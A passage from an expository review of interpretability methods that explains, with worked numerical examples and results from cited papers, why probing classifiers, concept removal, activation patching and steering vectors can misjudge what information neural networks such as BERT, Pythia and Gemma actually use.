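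2. Project out that direction by replacing every vector h with h′ = h − (w · h)w. The old probe now gives the same output for every text, because w · h′ = 0.
3. Train a new linear probe on the reduced vectors and project out its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new linear probe does no better than guessing.
5. Run the rest of the model on the reduced vectors and compare its predictions with the original ones.

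For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w · h = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6w from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), which is perpendicular to w. The comparison in the last step needs a control, because deleting many directions can damage a model regardless of what information they contain. The usual control is to delete the same number of random directions.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT to test, for instance, whether it needs part-of-speech information to predict words. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it. They therefore called for more scrutiny of claims about a model's behaviour that are based on probe scores.

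Amnesic probing makes two assumptions: that the procedure really has removed the property, and that it has removed nothing else the model needs.

### What removal leaves behind and what it destroys

Kumar and colleagues (2022) report in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that both assumptions can fail. They made the setting as favourable as possible for a probe that uses only the property's own features. The trained probe still put some weight on other features, so its direction was a mixture of the two.

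A small example shows how one mixed direction can cause both failures. Let h = (t, c), where t is the property and c is another feature. Both are +1 or −1, and they agree in 90% of examples. A probe with weights (2, 1) classifies t perfectly, since 2t always outweighs c. Training with a penalty on large weights can produce a probe like this because c usually agrees with t. The table shows what happens when a researcher projects out the probe's direction.

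| t | c | Share of examples | Vector before | Vector after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −0.4) |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | (1, −1) | (0.6, −1.2) |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | (−1, 1) | (−0.6, 1.2) |

The property is still there. A new linear probe can predict t correctly 90% of the time from the sign of the second coordinate, and a nonlinear probe that also uses the coordinate's size can be right every time.

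Suppose the model answers "yes" when the second coordinate is above 0.5, so it uses c and ignores t. In the first row, the projection lowers this coordinate from 1 to 0.4, and the answer changes to "no". The model's output therefore changes on 45% of all examples, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it uses t. A second round of removal would also delete all information about c, because the four remaining vectors lie on one line. The usual control, removing a few random directions, wouldn't expose the mistake, because in a vector with hundreds of entries it would hardly affect c.

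Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned the two assumptions into scores. Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes other properties. (This is a different quantity from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.) They combine the two in a harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

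An intervention that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.5, but the intervention's reliability is 0. Canby and colleagues compared several methods and found a trade-off between the two scores, with no method consistently doing well on both. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that one might expect this trade-off because a more powerful intervention can change the target more completely but can also do more damage to other properties.

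*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) computes selectivity using a separate validation probe for each property that the intervention should leave unchanged. It takes the distance between the probe's probabilities before and after the intervention, divides it by the largest possible distance, and subtracts the result from 1. If the probabilities move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the distance is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so the selectivity is 0.67. With a completeness of 0.9, the reliability would be 0.77.

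The paper reports perfect completeness for its method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and higher reliability than three alternatives on all but one of its test suites. But these scores also come from probes. A perfect score means that the validation probe's output changed as intended, though traces of the original value could remain in a form that probe can't read.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

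Many studies delete only the first probe's direction. They treat a large drop in performance as evidence that the model uses the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* argues that both inferences are unsound, because one deletion rarely removes the property. If a vector stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy, deleting that copy leaves the second intact. The model then fails if it relied on the first copy and succeeds if it relied on the second, but the vector still contains y in both cases.

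The experiments used small networks with four layers and vectors of 128 numbers. The networks included transformers, two kinds of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU), and two versions of Mamba, a newer architecture that also updates a running state. They learned three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd or even number of ones so far (parity), computing the combined result of a series of permutations, and tracking the current depth of nested brackets.

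After a single deletion, a new probe on the same layer recovered almost all the original accuracy, coming within 0.02 of the first probe in 58 of 60 runs. On brackets, deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. On parity and permutations, accuracy never fell by more than 4.9%, which would normally suggest that the networks didn't use what the probe read.

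The paper then used Elazar and colleagues' procedure to remove up to 100 directions. The table gives averages over four runs for some of the 15 combinations of task and network. The loss is the share of a network's above-chance accuracy that disappears.

| Task (chance accuracy) | Network | Directions removed | Accuracy of a new probe | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
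| Parity (0.50) | Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| | Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Permutations (0.17) | Transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| Bracket depth (0.09) | Transformer | 100 | 0.314 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

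On parity and permutations, directions that had seemed irrelevant individually were essential together, while deleting random directions did almost no damage. On brackets, deleting 100 random directions was also harmful, so deleting fewer gives a better comparison. The transformer lost 0.829 with 32 probe directions deleted and 0.038 with 32 random directions deleted.

This is strong evidence that the networks depend on these directions, but weaker evidence that they need the property. Removing up to 100 directions reduced the probe to chance in every run for only three of the 15 combinations. In the LSTM trained on parity, a new probe was still right 86% of the time after the network had lost nearly all its above-chance accuracy. The network failed while most of the information was still readable, which is an objection the paper raises to single deletions.

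The three complete removals also had different effects. Two caused an almost total loss of task performance, while the results for the third, Mamba on parity, varied widely between runs. In one run, removing 23 directions lowered the probe's score to 0.514, about chance, but the network still solved the task as well as before. It may have stored parity in a nonlinear form, or the information may have reached the output by another route.

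The size of a drop also depends on how the rest of the network reacts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that when researchers disable attention heads, later parts of a model can partly compensate, so a small drop may understate the heads' normal role. A large drop can overstate a component's role if disabling it also disturbs the parts that receive its signals. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately for this reason, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover.

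### Readable in one layer, used in another

The layer with the highest probe score can be the wrong layer for an intervention. *Refit the Probe* fine-tuned Pythia-160M on the bracket task. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, at 98.8%, but deleting the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 percentage points. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where the deletion lowered the model's accuracy by less than one point. The largest drop was 46 points, at layer 19. The largest drops varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 20 points.

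Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between the information probes can read and the information the model uses. They studied a vision transformer that counts shapes. It has one vector for each image patch and a separate summary vector that determines its answer. Huang and Chang used activation patching, which copies vectors from one image's run into another's. In the middle layers, they copied an object's vector from a two-object image to the same place in the run for a one-object image. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes read the count poorly from such vectors. In the final layers, probes read the count from object vectors with over 90% accuracy, but copying those vectors had no effect on the answer.

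The network's design explains the second result. An object's vector can affect the answer only while later attention steps can still pass its information to the summary vector. After that, the vector may contain the exact count without affecting the answer. The middle-layer vectors seem to contain only partial information about the total, since copying three object vectors from an image with four objects into an image with one never produced the answer 4.

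### What a truth probe reads and what changes the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar mismatch within a single probe. They used a truth direction from Bürger and colleagues' work in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with the model instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting it out changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the model depends on it to some extent.

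Tiwari and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to divide the direction into parts. The autoencoder approximates h as a sum Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of entry i and fᵢ is how active that entry is. The probe's output is therefore roughly Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ). They ranked the 16,384 entries by the size of w · dᵢ, and again by how strongly a small change in fᵢ would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 entries were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance alone would give fewer than one.

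The table shows the effect of deleting 16 entries chosen in different ways.

| Entries deleted | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output, counting activity | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Strongest predicted effect on the model's preference | 5.4% | 0.055 |
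| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The best-aligned entries changed the probe's output more than three times as much as the entries that were high in both rankings, but they changed the answer half as often. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a probe's weights alone can't identify the features a model uses.

The first row makes the separation between probe and model look less sharp. Tiwari and colleagues chose those entries only for their contribution to the probe's output, yet deleting them changed almost as many of the model's answers as removing the whole direction. For this probe, then, the entries that contributed most to its output were also among the most important for the model's behaviour. Alignment is a poor guide partly because an entry can point in exactly the probe's direction and still contribute almost nothing if it is rarely active.

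It is also unclear whether these features represent truth. In one test, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements before any deletion. Deleting the 16 entries that were high in both rankings changed 12% of the "True" answers to "False" and 4% of the "False" answers to "True". The entries may partly represent a tendency to answer "True" regardless of the statement.

### Steering toward an answer that probes can't read

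Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its vectors. A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as giving a country's capital. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed each function vector as the difference between the model's mean vectors on prompts with and without worked examples of the task.

Nadaf expected steering to fail where the answer was not readable. The study covered 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 72 combinations in all. To read the answer, Nadaf applied the model's output layer to vectors from earlier layers (the logit lens). An answer counted as readable if, at the best layer, the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases. Steering counted as successful if more than 10% of the steered answers were correct.

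| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens does not read the answer | 10 | 1 |

The ten cases where only steering succeeded include naming capitals with Llama-3.1-8B. Steering reached 88% accuracy, while the logit lens never got above 5.6%. (Nadaf also writes that steering did at least as well as the logit lens in every combination, which the three cases in the top right contradict.)

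The logit lens is a limited readout, so Nadaf also trained an MLP probe, and a control probe on shuffled answers. The MLP could read the answer in five of the ten cases. For the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the right letter was among the MLP's top ten guesses 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens. In the other five cases, neither method could read the answer. For the colours of objects, the MLP scored 82% to 88%, but the control scored 88% to 99%, because there are so few common colours that ten guesses nearly always include the right one.

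These readouts mostly came from prompts without steering, where the model may never have computed the answer. The function vector seems to act more like an instruction that later layers carry out. It works best when Nadaf adds it in early layers, and applying the output layer to the vector itself gives mostly unrelated tokens. Steering can therefore produce an answer that was not in the vectors beforehand, which is consistent with the probes failing to find it.

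Nadaf also applied the logit lens after steering. Its accuracy rose from 1% to 92% for object colours in Mistral's instruction-tuned model, but stayed below 8% for capitals in Llama. The Llama result is strange, because at the last layer the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, and the steered model was usually right. Scoring may explain some of the gap, since a steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the logit lens was scored only on the first. For first letters, a steered answer counted if the correct letter appeared anywhere in three tokens, which could easily happen by chance.

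Successful steering doesn't show how a model normally works either. *Refit the Probe* cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who found that an intervention can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

### When a probe beats the model's own answer

Sometimes a probe gives the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows that we can't conclude from this that the model had the answer and lost it before the output.

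Their prompts list several names, each with a task, then add distracting text and ask for one name's task. In one set of 400 prompts with six names each, the fully trained Pythia-1.4B chose the wrong task 272 times. A probe on the model's vectors identified the correct task in 225 of those cases.

Their counterexample has two equally likely correct answers, 0 and 1. The model's final state equals the correct answer, and the model computes a score for each option from that state:

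| Correct answer | Final state | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever the correct answer is 1. A probe on the final state is right on every one of these errors. But the model's scores also contain the full bit of information about the correct answer, because the score for 1 is −1 when 1 is correct and −2 when it isn't. That bit is lost only when the model picks the higher score. The probe does better than the model because it learned from correct labels, so it can correct a constant bias against the answer 1.

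To find out whether information was lost before the output, a researcher should compare the probe with a second decoder trained on the model's scores. By the data-processing inequality, the scores can't contain more information than the state that produced them. If the probe clearly outperforms an equally capable decoder of the scores, some information was probably lost between the state and the scores.

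Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this comparison on 193 errors by the fully trained Pythia-1.4B and found no advantage for the final state. The decoder for the final state was right 14.0% of the time, and the decoder for the scores 18.1%. Random guessing among the six listed tasks would be right 16.7% of the time, so neither decoder had learned much from its roughly 20 training examples per answer. The experiment could therefore hardly have detected a loss of information, even if there was one.

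They also tried to repair errors by steering the vectors away from the model's answer and toward the probe's. The table shows how many errors this repaired at two stages of Pythia-1.4B's training.

| Training step | Errors | Toward the probe's answer | Toward the correct answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 298 | 56 | 239 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 174 | 241 | 21 |

By the end of training, steering toward the probe's answer raised accuracy on all prompts from 32.3% to 75.3%. At step 8,000, it lowered accuracy slightly. Steering toward the correct answer already worked well at that stage, so the main problem was that the probe often chose the wrong target. Steering toward the correct answer repaired 183 more errors than steering toward the probe's answer. The two interventions are identical when the probe is right, so the probe was wrong on at least 183 of the 298 errors.

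The repairs show that the later layers respond when someone changes these directions, but not that the model uses them on its own, as Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge.

### Predicting the vectors from the properties

A probe score doesn't show how much a property contributes to a vector. To measure this, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of prediction in *Beyond Decodability*. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the model's vectors from a list of known properties. Its error is the unexplained variance, 1 − R². They remove one property from the list, fit the regression again and record how much the error rises.

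Suppose a speech model's vector is (10a, b), where a shows which of two speakers is talking and b shows which of two sounds they are making. Each variable is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. An ordinary probe can predict either variable perfectly, so it gives both the same score. For the encoding probe, removing a raises the unexplained variance from 0 to 100/101, or about 0.99, while removing b raises it to about 0.01.

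The encoding probe can also separate correlated properties. If a vector contains only a word's identity, an ordinary probe can still predict part of speech fairly well. When an encoding probe's inputs already include the word's identity, removing part of speech from them doesn't raise the error. Conditional probing also controls for word identity, but it doesn't show how much of the vector each property explains.

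In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer and with every class weighted equally. Yet speaker identity contributed less to the reconstruction than either speech sounds or acoustic measurements such as pitch. After Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model to recognise speakers, speaker identity explained almost everything the probe could reconstruct in the top layers. Speech sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction there, but an ordinary probe could still identify them with better than baseline accuracy.

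For BERT, removing either static word embeddings or syntactic features raised the reconstruction error, and removing the word embeddings raised it more. Shen and colleagues infer that BERT represents syntax beyond what the words alone explain. But their syntactic features include a word's position and the length of the sentence. BERT's input contains positions, so these two features could improve the reconstruction even if the vectors contained no grammar.

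The comparison between feature sets is also uneven, because the word embeddings have 100 dimensions. In wav2vec2, compressing them to 25 dimensions cut their contribution to 57% of its original value, and compressing them to 10 cut it to 29%. Shen and colleagues therefore trust comparisons of one feature set across models more than rankings of different sets within a model.

They also say that the encoding probe is observational and can't establish which information a model uses. If the speech model in the example had to name the sound, its output would depend only on b, yet the encoding probe would attribute 99% of the vector's variance to the speaker.
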